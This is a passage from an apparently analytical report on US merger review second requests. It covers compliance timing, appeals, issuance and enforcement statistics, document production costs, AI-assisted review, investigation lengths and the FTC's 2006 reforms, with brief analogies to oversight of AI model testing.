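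In its bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount certified substantial compliance 48 days after the DOJ's second request. Fortes and Eichelberger (2026) called that speed remarkable in *Paramount's 2nd request certification with US DOJ a bold move*. But the DOJ could keep investigating after the waiting period expired, because Paramount was not yet ready to close. A fast certification puts much pressure on an agency only when nothing else is delaying the deal.

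Other parties have reasons to comply slowly. A company that is unsure of its deal may not want to spend millions of dollars answering a second request. A 2015 FTC study found that some parties were slow to comply while rival bids were pending. Waiting makes sense for a buyer that expects to be outbid, since its work would be wasted if the other bidder won.

Blockbuster and Paramount also faced rival bids, and both rushed. Each was trying to buy a company whose board preferred another buyer, and each had to convince shareholders that antitrust law would not stop it. Blockbuster feared that shareholders would choose Movie Gallery if its own offer faced an FTC lawsuit. Showing an advantage with regulators was a key part of Paramount's plan to defeat Netflix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paramount Seeks Quick Antitrust Review of Warner Bros. Bid* (2026). Both had made tender offers, so the target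 could not prolong the waiting period. A rival bid can therefore speed up a response or slow it down, depending on whether the party needs clearance to win. The agency is thus not always responsible for a long wait after a second request.

### Whether the internal appeal is a real check

Critics object that the agency judges its own demands. Staff of the Antitrust Modernization Commission wrote that the agency effectively determines whether a party has substantially complied. They also cited a 1997 article by William Kolasky and James Lowe, who argued that the agencies shape merger policy "with only occasional judicial oversight". In 2000 Congress considered having a magistrate, a judicial officer from outside the agency, hear appeals about second requests, but chose an agency official instead.

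The early record gives the critics some support. Nobody had used the new appeal by June 2001, when the FTC reported to Congress. One lawyer told the FTC that he would have used it had it been available for his client's case, but several others worried that an appeal would damage relations with the investigating staff. That worry is reasonable, because the same staff recommend whether the agency should sue.

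Blockbuster had less to lose by March 2005, since it was already heading for court. Its appeal failed within a day, and the FTC's acting General Counsel is the first lawyer listed on the complaint filed the day after. The statute may well allow this, because the lawsuit concerned compliance and not the merger itself, but a company could hardly regard the office about to sue it as a neutral judge of its appeal.

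In 2001 the FTC sought to resolve most disagreements over second requests before they reached an appeal. Under its rules, staff should invite the company to a conference, ordinarily within five business days of the second request, and narrow the request if a less burdensome one would meet the needs of the investigation. Conferences that happened late had often been postponed at the company's request. Lawyers who had represented companies told the FTC that the process worked reasonably well, although some thought negotiations over the scope of a request took too long. Some also thought moving appeals to the General Counsel had made them more credible.

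Companies may not use the appeal process because negotiation works or because they are afraid to complain, and the FTC's interviews contain evidence of both. Having a magistrate hear appeals would have answered the objection that the agency judges its own case, but companies would still have feared annoying the staff, who would still be running the investigation.

A company that believes it has complied can also bring the dispute before a judge by announcing a closing date and waiting for the agency to sue, as Blockbuster did. The agency then has to show that the response fell short. But this works only if the company is ready to close. Many merging companies are still waiting for shareholders or foreign regulators when they certify compliance, so it is usually easier for them to send the missing files.

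## How often second requests are issued and how they end

The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice let nearly all deals through in the first month, so few merging companies ever have to certify compliance with a second request. The agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives the numbers at each stage.

### From 2,006 deals to 41 second requests

Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025, and the FTC and DOJ had the power to issue a second request in 1,944 of them. Of those 1,944, the agencies opened an initial investigation in 189, or 9.7% (97 by the FTC and 92 by the DOJ). They issued second requests in 41, or 2.1% (20 by the FTC and 21 by the DOJ), so roughly one initial investigation in five led to a second request. The 41 is a count of investigations, so a deal in which both buyer and seller receive a request counts once.

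The agencies calculate their percentages from the 1,944 "adjusted transactions". They leave out deals for which only one side filed properly, deals that turned out not to need a filing, deals that the parties withdrew before the clock started, and certain exempt deals in finance and other regulated industries. If a buyer files several times in a year as its stake in the same company grows, they count one deal, because in practice they would issue only one second request. The adjustment makes little difference in 2025, when the 41 second requests are 2.1% of adjusted transactions and 2.0% of all 2,006 reported deals. Some writers divide by all reported deals and others by the adjusted number, so their percentages for the same year can differ slightly.

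### The rate over time

| Fiscal year | Deals in which a second request was possible | Second requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,772 | 54 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 1,992 | 51 | 2.6% |
| 2018 | 2,028 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 2,030 | 61 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 1,580 | 48 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 3,413 | 66 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,029 | 47 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,735 | 37 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 1,973 | 59 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 1,944 | 41 | 2.1% |

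Over the ten years, the agencies issued 509 second requests, about 51 a year, in 2.4% of eligible deals. They issued 48 in 2020 and 47 in 2022, but the rate fell from 3.0% to 1.6% because the number of eligible deals nearly doubled.

Majoras reported annual rates of between 2% and 4.1% for 1998 to 2005, based on all reported deals. On the adjusted count, the rate peaked at 4.3% in fiscal 2002, after Congress raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million in February 2001. According to the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2008* (2009), companies reported 4,926 deals in fiscal 2000 and 1,187 in fiscal 2002. Second requests fell from 98 to 49, but the rate rose from 2.1% to 4.3% because the number of deals fell more sharply.

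The agencies attribute the drop in reported deals "to a considerable extent" to the new law, which raised the reporting threshold. The end of a merger boom at about the same time also contributed.

### Larger deals

The rate rises with the price of the deal. These are the figures for fiscal 2025:

| Value of deal | Deals | Initial investigations | Second requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $300 million | 542 | 27 (5.0%) | 4 (0.7%) |
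| $300 million to $500 million | 236 | 24 (10.2%) | 5 (2.1%) |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 548 | 43 (7.8%) | 12 (2.2%) |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 599 | 85 (14.2%) | 16 (2.7%) |
| Over $10 billion | 19 | 10 (52.6%) | 4 (21.1%) |

The 21.1% rate for the largest deals is based on only 19 deals, so one request more or fewer would change it by about five percentage points. But larger deals also received second requests more often in other years. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Biden Administration's HSR Data* (2024) combined fiscal 2021 and 2022 and found a rate of 4.4% for deals above $1 billion and 0.7% for those below $300 million.

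Big deals receive more second requests largely because the agencies investigate more of them. A large company usually sells more products in more places, which presumably makes it more likely that the merging companies compete somewhere. Once an investigation is open, size seems to matter less, at least below $10 billion. In fiscal 2025 the agencies issued a second request in 28% of their investigations of deals worth $500 million to $1 billion and in 19% of those worth $1 billion to $10 billion.

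### What follows a second request

Published counts of enforcement actions usually include lawsuits, settlements, and deals that the companies abandon or restructure during the investigation, but not cases that an agency simply closes.

A table from Majoras gives the FTC's results for each year from 1998 to 2005. The share of second requests that led to some enforcement action ranged from 44% for those issued in 2001 to 78% for those issued in 1999. Over the eight years, 164 of 243 investigations, or about two-thirds, led to enforcement action. The percentages exclude five investigations that were still open, and the table does not cover the DOJ.

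*Appendix O. Selected Hart-Scott-Rodino Statistics FY 1998-2002*, a table compiled from the annual reports, lists 267 second requests and 188 challenges by the DOJ over five years, a ratio of 70%. Majoras used a different method, following the second requests issued in a given year to their outcomes, whenever those came, while the appendix counts the challenges an agency made during the year. The results can differ widely. Both tables show 27 second requests from the FTC in 2001, but Majoras found that 12 of them (44%) led to enforcement action, while the appendix lists 23 challenges that year, which would be 85%.

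Morgan Lewis also calculated the ratio of enforcement actions to second requests in each period. The ratio was between 73% and 80% for three successive administrations, and the firm concluded that most second requests end in enforcement action. That is probably right for those years, but the ratio doesn't measure the share of second requests that end in enforcement. Some actions concern deals that never needed a filing, and others, such as the DOJ's suit against UnitedHealth and Amedisys, follow second requests from earlier years. In fiscal 2022 the agencies took 50 enforcement actions and issued 47 second requests, so the ratio was above 100%.

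The same crude ratio of enforcement actions to second requests has been lower recently. In fiscal 2025 the agencies took 18 enforcement actions, two of them against deals that the companies had not reported, and issued 41 second requests, a ratio of 44%. *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*, by Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, puts the previous year's total at 32 actions, against 59 second requests, a ratio of 54%. Because outcomes can come a year or more after the request, two years are too few to show that second requests have become less likely to end in action.

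The most complete evidence comes from *Merger Enforcement Statistics* (Billman and Salop, 2023), which is based on a database of all 969 deals that received a second request from either agency between 2001 and 2020. According to a summary of the paper, the agencies cleared 28% of the deals unchanged and settled about 40%, while the companies abandoned about 30%. Very few went to trial. Because the database tracks each deal to its end, it avoids comparing one year's requests with another year's results. Companies sometimes abandon a merger for reasons unrelated to antitrust, such as a better offer from someone else, so the agencies did not necessarily cause all of the abandonments.

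Only a partial count is available for 2026. The law firm Akin Gump tracks second requests through agency announcements, company disclosures and court filings. Its *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) counts 16 publicly disclosed investigations that ended in the first half of the year. Seven ended in settlements, two ended when the companies abandoned their deals, and none led to a complaint in court. The agencies closed the other seven without action and published a statement explaining why for only one.

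By this count, nine of the 16 investigations, or 56%, ended in a settlement or an abandonment. That falls within Majoras's range, but a single case would change the share by about six points. Akin Gump counts deals abandoned for any reason, while the agencies now try to count only those abandoned because of their scrutiny. The sample size is also slightly uncertain, because the firm says that 57.9% of disclosed investigations in the same half-year ended with an agency press release. That percentage fits 11 of 19 cases but is impossible with 16.

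A bigger problem is that many investigations never become public. The HSR Act binds the agencies to confidentiality. Listed companies often have to disclose a second request, but other companies may say nothing. By mid-2026 the agencies had issued press releases about the outcomes of only 14 of the 41 investigations in which they sent second requests in fiscal 2025. An agency probably closed most of the others quietly, since lawsuits and formal settlements are public. Akin Gump's count therefore probably overstates the share of investigations that end in a settlement.

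Press releases alone give an even more distorted picture. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2025) found that the agencies announced 17 enforcement actions in 2024, and that more than 82% of them were lawsuits or abandoned deals. Anyone relying on those announcements would have concluded that a second request usually leads to one of those two outcomes.

### What a low rate shows

Majoras argued that the agencies "exercise significant restraint" in issuing second requests, citing the low rate of requests and the large share that led to enforcement action. If staff issued them carelessly, far more of the investigations should have ended without enforcement action.

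Salop and Scott Morton (2020), in *The 2010 HMGs Ten Years Later*, look at similar figures and argue that the agencies have enough staff to investigate only the most worrying mergers and have to let other harmful ones through. An overstretched agency, like a restrained one, would issue few second requests and take action after most of them, so the success rate cannot show which description fits.

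The agencies' response to merger surges suggests that limited resources hold down the number of second requests. Salop and Scott Morton point out that second requests stayed between 42 and 55 a year from 2010 to 2018, while the number of deals ranged from under 1,300 to over 2,000. They also calculate that the agencies' budgets fell by about 30% relative to merger activity after 2011. In the boom that followed their paper, eligible deals more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and 2021, but second requests rose by only 38%, and the next year they fell back to 47. In Competition Policy International's *Making the Second Request Process Both More Streamlined and More Rigorous* (2021), the FTC complained that the merger wave had "taxed" the agencies after years of stagnant funding.

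This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that staffing limits the number of second requests. The extra deals in a boom may be mostly harmless, for example if cheap credit brings in buyers that own nothing in the target's industry. Any limit also varies over time. The agencies issued 111 second requests in fiscal 1999, when each investigation probably took less work.

The rate is also low because the agencies can clear most deals with little review. In each year from 2016 to 2020, they granted early termination to more than half of all reported deals, which usually meant they had finished their review before the waiting period ended. They now seem to rely more on the filings and less on initial investigations. In fiscal 2008 they opened 293 investigations and issued 41 second requests. In fiscal 2025 they opened 189 and again issued 41. They may have become better at identifying problems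 from the filings, or they may have had less time to investigate.

None of these explanations alone accounts for the size of the percentage, which also depends on how many harmless deals must be reported. Suppose that 60 mergers a year threaten competition, and that the agencies issue second requests in 50 of them and in no others. If companies must report 1,000 deals a year, the rate is 5%. If Congress lowers the reporting threshold so that another 1,000 harmless deals must be reported, the rate drops to 2.5%, even though the agencies still catch the same 50 mergers and miss the same ten.

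The rate for fiscal 2025 would also have been higher if the law had covered only deals worth more than $1 billion. The agencies would have issued 20 second requests in 618 deals, or 3.2% instead of 2.1%, but they could not have issued the other 21. The rate is low partly because the law requires notice of so many deals, so a testing body that is notified only of the few most capable AI models should not expect a rate as low.

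Judging whether the agencies choose the right mergers to investigate would require knowing how many harmful mergers they let through and how many harmless ones they held up, and the rate of second requests doesn't measure either. Salop and Scott Morton cite studies which found that several significant completed mergers had reduced competition, in some cases even after a settlement. Between 2001 and 2020, the agencies cleared 28% of the deals that received a second request without changes, and the companies closed them as originally proposed. These deals, about 270 in all, give a rough idea of how many harmless mergers were held up.

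## What the parties produce, what it costs and how long it takes

In the earlier example of an ordinary merger, the two companies took 105 of the 165 days to answer their second requests. Companies spend much of that time producing documents. A large company holds millions of them, and its lawyers must find the relevant ones, remove those it may lawfully withhold, and deliver the rest in a form the agency can use.

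### From preserving files to certification

The company first has to turn off the automatic deletion of emails and chats, tell employees to keep anything relevant, and set aside backup tapes. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair. Amedisys, for example, could not produce a month of emails that its archive had lost.

The lawyers then negotiate with the agency's staff over whose files to search. The FTC acknowledged in its 2021 statement in Competition Policy International that these negotiations are "sometimes quite extensive". The company wants a short list of these people, known as custodians, but the staff want it to include everyone who might have written something revealing, and at first they know little about who that might be. According to Majoras, the FTC once looked through the most damaging documents from past investigations to see whether they came from people in particular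 jobs, but decided that limiting searches by job would not work.

Technicians then copy the custodians' mailboxes, laptops, shared folders, phones and paper files, including any files an assistant keeps for them. Budgets, contracts and financial reports usually come from central files, so the company can supply them without searching anyone's mailbox.

Many of the collected files are copies. An email sent to ten custodians turns up in ten mailboxes. Software computes a short code from the contents of each file, and if two files have the same code, reviewers need to read only one of them.

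The reviewers, often lawyers hired by the hour, decide whether each document falls within the second request and whether it is privileged. A document is usually privileged if it contains legal advice or a request for it. Copying a lawyer on an email about prices does not make the email privileged, so reviewers often have to read the whole exchange. Documents from foreign offices may also need translating.

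Meanwhile, the company's technical staff and outside economists extract the business data. They have to learn what each field in a database means, match records from different systems and check the results. Blockbuster's incorrect rental prices came from a programming error at this stage.

The lawyers also draft the written answers with help from managers. *While Compiling the Second Request Response*, another chapter in the American Bar Association's handbook on merger review, advises drafting these answers carefully because the government may use them as exhibits if it asks a court to stop the deal. An estimate of a rival's market share can therefore take several rounds of drafting.

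Finally, the company prepares a privilege log, a list of the documents it is withholding and the reasons. It also has to deliver everything in a format the agency can read. The FTC's *Bureau of Competition Production Guide* (2023) sets out the formats staff generally require and invites companies to ask about technical problems before submitting. Many companies send documents in batches, which lawyers call a rolling production, and certify compliance after the last batch.

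### Why custodians drive the cost

According to Majoras, the number of employees whose files a company must search is one of the most important influences on the cost of an investigation. The number and type of specifications matter much less, because many of the costs of searching an employee's files are fixed.

If the agency adds one custodian, the company has to interview that person, copy another mailbox and pay someone to read thousands more documents, even if few turn out to be relevant. Adding a question, such as one about customer complaints, creates less work because the reviewers only have to look for one more topic in files they are already reading.

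*While Compiling the Second Request Response* seems to disagree, identifying the number of products as the most important influence on the scope of a second request, followed by the geographic area. The company must answer every interrogatory and many of the document requests separately for each product. Some second requests have covered ten or more products.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Majoras was writing about cost, while the handbook covers scope, and more products usually mean more custodians because different people manage different products. But some questions are expensive to answer even when few custodians are involved. For example, technicians could spend weeks on a request for ten years of individual sales from a database that nobody maintains any more.

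The same reasoning may not apply to AI testing. A developer can take the results of automated tests from a few computer systems, so the number of employees hardly matters. But if a testing body asks what the developer's staff knew about a dangerous behaviour, the developer has to search their messages, and the cost will rise with the number of people, as it does in a merger.

### Volume and cost

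The best-known figures are about 20 years old. The FTC's *Empirical Analysis of 2006 Merger Process Reforms* (2015) cites a survey by the American Bar Association's antitrust section, which Joseph Angland sent to the Antitrust Modernization Commission in February 2007. The survey covered 23 second requests from the two agencies, and the companies had searched the files of a median of 94 custodians and a mean of 126.

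Not every company answered every question. Eighteen reported their total cost. The median was $3.3 million, and a few very expensive cases raised the mean to $5.2 million. The median bill was $2.4 million for lawyers and paralegals and $300,000 for economists. Lawyers chose whether to take part, and those with a painful case may have been more willing to.

Practising lawyers gave the Antitrust Modernization Commission a higher estimate of $5 million to $10 million per party for a typical second request, according to the commission's staff memorandum. The memorandum also cites a 2003 study by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that the American process cost more than twice as much as a typical in-depth review in the European Union. All these amounts are unadjusted for inflation and would be considerably higher in today's dollars.

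Companies rarely publish what they spend. The commission invited them to report their costs, but none supplied its own figures. RAND, a research organisation, had similar difficulty when it studied the cost of producing electronic documents in lawsuits and government investigations. It had to promise confidentiality to eight very large companies, and obtained at least some reliable cost data for 57 cases.

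The number of documents grew quickly in the years before the survey. According to Majoras, the FTC had received only two productions of more than a million pages in a fiscal year "several years ago", but nine in fiscal 2005. It issued 25 second requests that year. Susan Creighton of the FTC told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that, according to one source, an employee who kept four boxes of documents in 1998 would probably keep about 140 by 2005.

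Companies later searched fewer people's files. In a study of 162 investigations from fiscal 2006 to 2013, the FTC found that buyers searched the files of 30 custodians on average, and the companies they were buying searched those of 22. The FTC had introduced a conditional limit of 35 custodians in 2006. Different samples probably explain part of the gap from the earlier survey, since the FTC studied its own cases and the bar association relied on volunteers from cases at both agencies.

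None of these figures includes the cost of delay. If a merger would save the companies $50 million a year, each month of waiting costs them about $4.2 million, more than the median bill in the bar association's survey. They would therefore pay more for reviewers to close the deal a month sooner. Delay also ties up managers and gives employees and customers time to leave, though these losses are harder to measure.

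### An illustrative calculation

A rough estimate of review cost is the number of custodians, multiplied by the documents each one has, multiplied by the cost of reading a document. The inputs below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and real cases vary widely:

- Each custodian has 20,000 documents left after the software has removed copies.
- A reviewer costs $50 an hour and reads 50 documents an hour, so each document costs $1.
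- The company employs 50 reviewers for 40 hours a week, and together they read 100,000 documents a week.

| Custodians | Documents | Review cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 1,880,000 | $1,880,000 | 19 weeks |
| 35 | 700,000 | $700,000 | 7 weeks |
| 20 | 400,000 | $400,000 | 4 weeks |

The result for 94 custodians is a little below the survey's median bill for lawyers and paralegals, so the assumptions are not absurd. That bill also covers other work, such as negotiating with staff and drafting answers.

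Each custodian adds $20,000 to the cost. Another specification that made every document take 1% longer to read would add only $7,000 to a search of 35 custodians. Cutting the number of custodians from 94 to 35 saves $1.18 million and about 12 weeks. The company could save the same time by hiring more reviewers, but it would save no money, and the new reviewers would need training.

The calculation probably overstates the cost of long lists of custodians. Colleagues who work on the same product send each other the same emails, so the ninetieth custodian is likely to add fewer new documents than the tenth. The calculation also leaves out economists and data extraction, which the company has to pay for even if it searches only a few people's files.

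### Software that sorts the documents

Companies have used software for years to reduce the number of documents people have to read. In predictive coding, lawyers mark a set of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which words and patterns distinguish the two groups and then scores the remaining documents. People read those with high scores, and the company sets most of the others aside.

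Suppose the software costs $100,000 to set up and test, and leaves a quarter of the documents for people to read. With the other assumptions unchanged, the cost for 94 custodians falls from $1.88 million to $570,000. For 35 custodians it falls from $700,000 to $275,000, and for 20 it falls from $400,000 to $200,000. The saving is proportionally larger in big cases because the $100,000 is the same in every case. With the software, cutting the number of custodians from 94 to 35 saves $295,000 instead of $1.18 million.

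The company still has to check what the software has missed. With 35 custodians, it sets 525,000 documents aside. Suppose lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 of these and find 15 that are relevant, or 1%. That suggests the company would fail to produce about 5,250 relevant documents. If reviewers found 47,250 relevant documents in the quarter of the documents they read, the search caught about 90% of the total. The sample is small, so the true number of missed documents could easily be anywhere between 3,000 and 9,000.

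A software search that misses 10% of the relevant documents may still do better than tired human reviewers. But with a measured miss rate, the agency can dispute whether it is low enough. The staff might accept 10% if the missing documents are routine invoices, but object if they include the chief executive's messages about the merger.

According to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, both agencies' model requests require a company to describe its search methods in writing before it uses search terms, predictive coding, deduplication or similar technology. Under the FTC's previous version, a company only had to identify the technology, and could do so after producing the documents. Describing the methods first takes some time, but a company that learns of an objection after reviewing 700,000 documents may have to start again.

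The DOJ also has a model agreement for predictive coding, in which it warns that the software relies on text and often does badly with spreadsheets, slides, diagrams and handwritten notes. If the software fails to sort such files properly, the company must review them by hand or work out another method with the DOJ. These files can matter in a merger case because companies often put pricing analyses in spreadsheets and strategy in slides.

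A large language model can follow written instructions, so lawyers don't need to train it with thousands of marked examples. At an expert panel reported by JD Supra, one speaker described a preliminary test of this approach. The testers gave a model the same instructions that contract lawyers receive and had it sort documents that human reviewers had already coded, to compare the results. The model also grouped its decisions by confidence level, which would let people concentrate on the doubtful ones.

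The panel thought it was too soon to rely fully on such models to find relevant documents, because of their cost, accuracy and security. It thought they might become part of the process within a couple of years. Models have become much cheaper and more capable since then, so the objections about cost and accuracy are weaker now. At an assumed five cents a document, a model could read all 1.88 million documents in the largest example for $94,000. People would still have to check a sample, settle the doubtful cases and make the final decisions on privilege.

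Law360's *How Generative AI May Aid Merger Clearance Process* predicts that automating document review, data analysis and compliance checks will save a lot of time and effort. The article comes from a consultancy, which may have an interest in optimistic forecasts. Even if the prediction is right, second requests may not become cheap. Email and electronic storage also made documents cheaper to handle, and companies responded by keeping far more of them. If reading a document costs almost nothing, agency staff will have less reason to agree to a short list of custodians.

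The agencies may use similar tools. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ Antitrust Division’s reported AI use raises the eDiscovery bar* advises companies to document their review methods carefully, because the DOJ reportedly uses AI and each side may now examine how the other's software works. Reading documents faster would help agency staff most after the parties certify compliance, when the staff have the least time left.

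### How long investigations take

Published averages for how long the process takes range from about six months to more than 13, partly because they measure different things. The FTC counted from the day it opened an investigation to its final action and found an average of 7.4 months for fiscal 2006 to 2013. Almost half of the investigations took less than seven months.

The law firm Dechert starts measuring earlier, on the day the companies announce the deal. It includes only "significant" investigations, which it defines as those that end in a settlement, a lawsuit, an official closing statement, or an abandoned deal that the agency announces in a press release. This leaves out investigations that an agency closes quietly. Akin Gump includes those if the companies have disclosed the second request. It also appears to count from the announcement or signing of the deal, and it stops when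 the agency decides whether to challenge the deal. Neither firm includes time spent in court afterwards.

| Source and period | Clock starts | Investigations covered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, fiscal 2006–2013 | Investigation opens | 162 at the FTC | 7.4 months |
| Dechert, 2025 | Deal announced | 16 with a public outcome | 12.3 months |
| Dechert, first half of 2026 | Deal announced | 9 with a public outcome | 9.9 months |
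| Akin Gump, third quarter of 2025 | Announcement or signing | Publicly disclosed | 13.1 months |
| Akin Gump, first half of 2026 | Announcement or signing | Publicly disclosed | 9.1 months |

Investigations got longer. Akin Gump's averages were regularly below eight months before 2015 and exceeded 12 months in 2025, the highest annual figure in about 30 years. Comparing the FTC's 7.4 months with Akin Gump's 13.1 would exaggerate the increase, because Akin Gump's figure includes the weeks or months before the companies file.

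The quarterly averages cover so few investigations that they warrant particular caution. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2025* (2025) also gives an average of 13.1 months for the third quarter of 2025, when only two investigations ended. The previous quarter's average, based on six, was 13.6 months.

Both firms report a clear improvement since then. Akin Gump credits the Trump administration's efforts to speed up reviews. It found that investigations averaged 8.0 months at the DOJ and 10.4 at the FTC in the first half of 2026. Its average was 9.9 months for cases that ended with an agency press release and 8.2 for those that ended without one. This gap suggests that Dechert's method, which leaves out cases closed without an announcement, makes the typical investigation look longer than it is.

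Part of the improvement comes from the firms counting each investigation in the period in which it ends. Many long investigations from the Biden administration ended in 2025 and raised that year's average. The average would have fallen afterward even if new cases had moved no faster.

Counting only new deals skews the average the other way, making reviews look too short. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* put the average for deals announced in 2025 at 9.3 months, but that left out the slow investigations, because any that ended by December had taken less than 12 months. By the middle of 2026, when 12 investigations of these deals had ended, Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) put the average at 9.8 months. It will probably rise as the slowest ones finish. Reviews seem to have become faster, but by less than the drop from 13.1 months to 9.1.

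Akin Gump notes that the longer filing form gave companies more work before they could file, which added time to any measure that starts with the announcement. That form has since been withdrawn, so averages may fall a little more without any change in how the agencies investigate. The DOJ also introduced an optional fast track in 2026, too recently to have affected these figures much.

Dechert now advises companies to allow about 10 months for a significant investigation, and another 6 to 12 if they want to be able to fight the agency in court. A merger contract normally has an end date after which either side may withdraw. Before a company knows whether it will receive a second request, it therefore has to negotiate an end date 16 to 22 months away if it wants to keep the option of litigating.

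### Where the months go

The FTC blamed long investigations on slow responses and on settlement negotiations. It did not publish how many days each accounted for, but the statute provides enough information for a rough estimate.

An average of 7.4 months is about 225 days. If the agency opens its investigation ten days after the filing and sends the second request on the thirtieth day, that takes up 20 days. The second waiting period takes another 30, and the FTC found that companies frequently promised to wait 30 days more. Subtracting these three periods leaves 145 days, or nearly five months. Most of that is probably response time, including the negotiations over custodians, but it also covers settlement talks and any further time the companies gave the agency.

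Individual cases are a poor guide to how long the response alone takes. Blockbuster and Paramount, which were racing rival bidders, both certified compliance within seven weeks, while Amedisys took about four months to produce its first response, which was defective. A company with more custodians and no rival could easily take longer.

In fiscal 2005, the FTC's investigations with a second request lasted an average of 168 days if they ended without enforcement action and 208 days if they ended with it. The 40-day difference gives some idea of how long it takes to negotiate a remedy or prepare a lawsuit, although mergers that end in enforcement action are probably also harder to investigate from the start.

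The companies are not responsible for the whole response time, because the stages overlap and the staff would need some of those weeks for their own work even if every document arrived on the first day. A dispute over custodians also delays the response, whether the company has offered too few or the staff have demanded too many.

The FTC's 2005 review of its procedures found that the process broke down in some cases and ran smoothly in others. Majoras attributed part of the difference to how people behaved. An investigation could take much longer if either side thought the other was unreasonable or untrustworthy.

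## The 2006 reforms and what they changed

On 16 February 2006, after a task force had spent a year studying its merger procedures, the FTC announced limits on second requests that would apply to every deal filed from the next day (FTC 2006). Most of these limits were concessions that staff already made in some cases, and they now became normal practice. The DOJ followed in December with similar changes. Both agencies wanted to make second requests cheaper without losing evidence they might need in court, so they asked the merging companies for something in return.

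### Thirty-five custodians, on six conditions

The FTC's main offer was a presumptive limit of 35 custodians for each party, which staff could exceed only with a senior official's approval. A party that wanted the limit had to accept six conditions.

Four of them were meant to help staff choose the right 35 people. The party had to supply its organisation charts and send at least one employee to meet staff in person and explain which colleagues knew about the deal, the products and the other issues in the request. If staff then asked for short written descriptions of particular employees' jobs, the party had seven business days to provide them. It also had to send someone who understood its databases and keep that person available until the two sides agreed on what data to produce. Staff could waive the requirement to meet in person.

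Majoras explained that staff sometimes negotiated over custodians with lawyers who didn't know who did what in their client's business. This lack of knowledge matters more when the list of custodians is short, because staff who search 35 people's files instead of 100 are more likely to miss the one manager who set the prices.

The condition on early production required a party to hand over its whole response 30 days before certifying substantial compliance. The second waiting period still began only at certification, so FTC staff would have about 60 days with the full response instead of 30. Antitrust Modernization Commission staff described this as agreeing to double the second waiting period. A party could avoid the condition by negotiating a rolling production or another timing agreement that suited both sides.

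In the earlier example of an ordinary merger, the seller finished its response on 15 July and the waiting period ended on 14 August. If both companies had accepted early production, the seller would have certified on 14 August, and the waiting period would have ended on Monday 14 September.

Majoras denied that this changed the HSR Act, since any party could refuse the offer and start the clock by complying in the usual way. She also thought most companies would lose little, because they already sent their documents in batches. When a company held everything back until it certified, the FTC had to analyse the merger, negotiate a settlement and prepare for trial in the same 30 days. Usually one side then asked for more time, and in the FTC's experience these last-minute extensions delayed the result more than a schedule agreed at the outset.

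The last condition applied only if the FTC sued. The party then had to join it in asking the judge for at least 60 days of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Staff could agree to a shorter period. Searching the files of only 35 people leaves some evidence uncollected, and the FTC wanted time to get it before trial. This was a risk for the companies because a long lawsuit could run past the end date in the merger contract. They would also find it harder to argue that the FTC, after months of investigation, should be ready for a quick trial.

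On the assumptions used earlier to estimate review costs, accepting the offer would save time only if it removed more than about 21 custodians from the search. Fifty reviewers would need about 1.4 days for each custodian's documents, so reviewing 21 custodians' documents would take about as long as the extra 30 days. A company that expected to search 94 people's files would save about 12 weeks by accepting the limit and lose about four. But a company that could negotiate its list down to 50 without accepting any conditions would close sooner by refusing the offer, although it would pay more for the review.

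### Who could lift the limit

Staff who wanted more than 35 custodians had to ask the Director of the Bureau of Competition, the part of the FTC that investigates mergers. The Director could approve more if the FTC was reasonably likely to need them to analyse the deal's effect on competition. Staff had to tell the party that they were asking and, where feasible, name the employees they wanted to add. Before the Director decided, the party could object in person, by telephone or in writing.

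If the Director approved the larger search, the party no longer had to produce its response early or agree to the 60 days of discovery. This was a sensible safeguard, because otherwise the FTC could have had both the extra time and the long list of custodians.

The FTC considered an absolute cap but rejected it because some mergers obviously need a wider search. Majoras gave the example of two companies with petrol stations in many local markets. The FTC also rejected a scale of limits based on the size of the deal or the industry, which it thought too complicated. The Antitrust Modernization Commission nevertheless recommended tiered limits in 2007, though three of its members did not join.

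The limit did not cover central files such as contracts, budgets and sales databases. Staff could still accept a shorter list.

### Older documents, backup tapes and privileged papers

The other presumptions applied whether or not a party accepted the six conditions. The FTC's model request had asked for three years of documents, and the reforms cut this to two, counting back from the date of the request. In recent cases with a three-year period, about a quarter of the material companies produced had been more than two years old, and in many investigations this older material had added little.

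The FTC also moved the cutoff date for document searches earlier. Companies had been producing documents written up to 30 days before certification, or up to 14 days before it for documents about competition or the deal, which often meant searching the same employees' files twice. Under the new presumption, the search ended 45 days before certification, or 45 days before production if a party produced its response early.

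Staff could lengthen the two-year period without asking the Director, for example in a market with long-term contracts, so the period was a weaker presumption than the limit on custodians.

Backup tapes hold copies of a company's files in case its systems fail. They are expensive to search because companies don't organize them for reading. Under the reforms, a company had to keep tapes from only two days, chosen by agency staff, and had to search them only for documents it could not get more easily elsewhere.

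A company could also submit a partial privilege log, which listed only the number of documents withheld from each custodian's files. Staff then had five business days to choose five custodians, or 10% of the total if that was more, and the company had to describe every document withheld from their files. A company with 35 custodians therefore avoided this work for 30 of them. In return, a company using a partial log had to promise to produce a complete one within 15 days of a demand if the FTC sued. McDavid and Krauss, partners at a law firm that represents merging companies, called the partial log a significant saving in *Merger Process Reforms* (2006), because a full log can take several weeks.

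The FTC became stricter on one point, requiring companies to consult staff before using software to remove duplicate documents. If the software keeps only one copy of an email, staff may not learn that the chief executive also received it. The surviving copy may even be in the files of someone who isn't on the list of custodians.

### No limit on data and no deadline for staff

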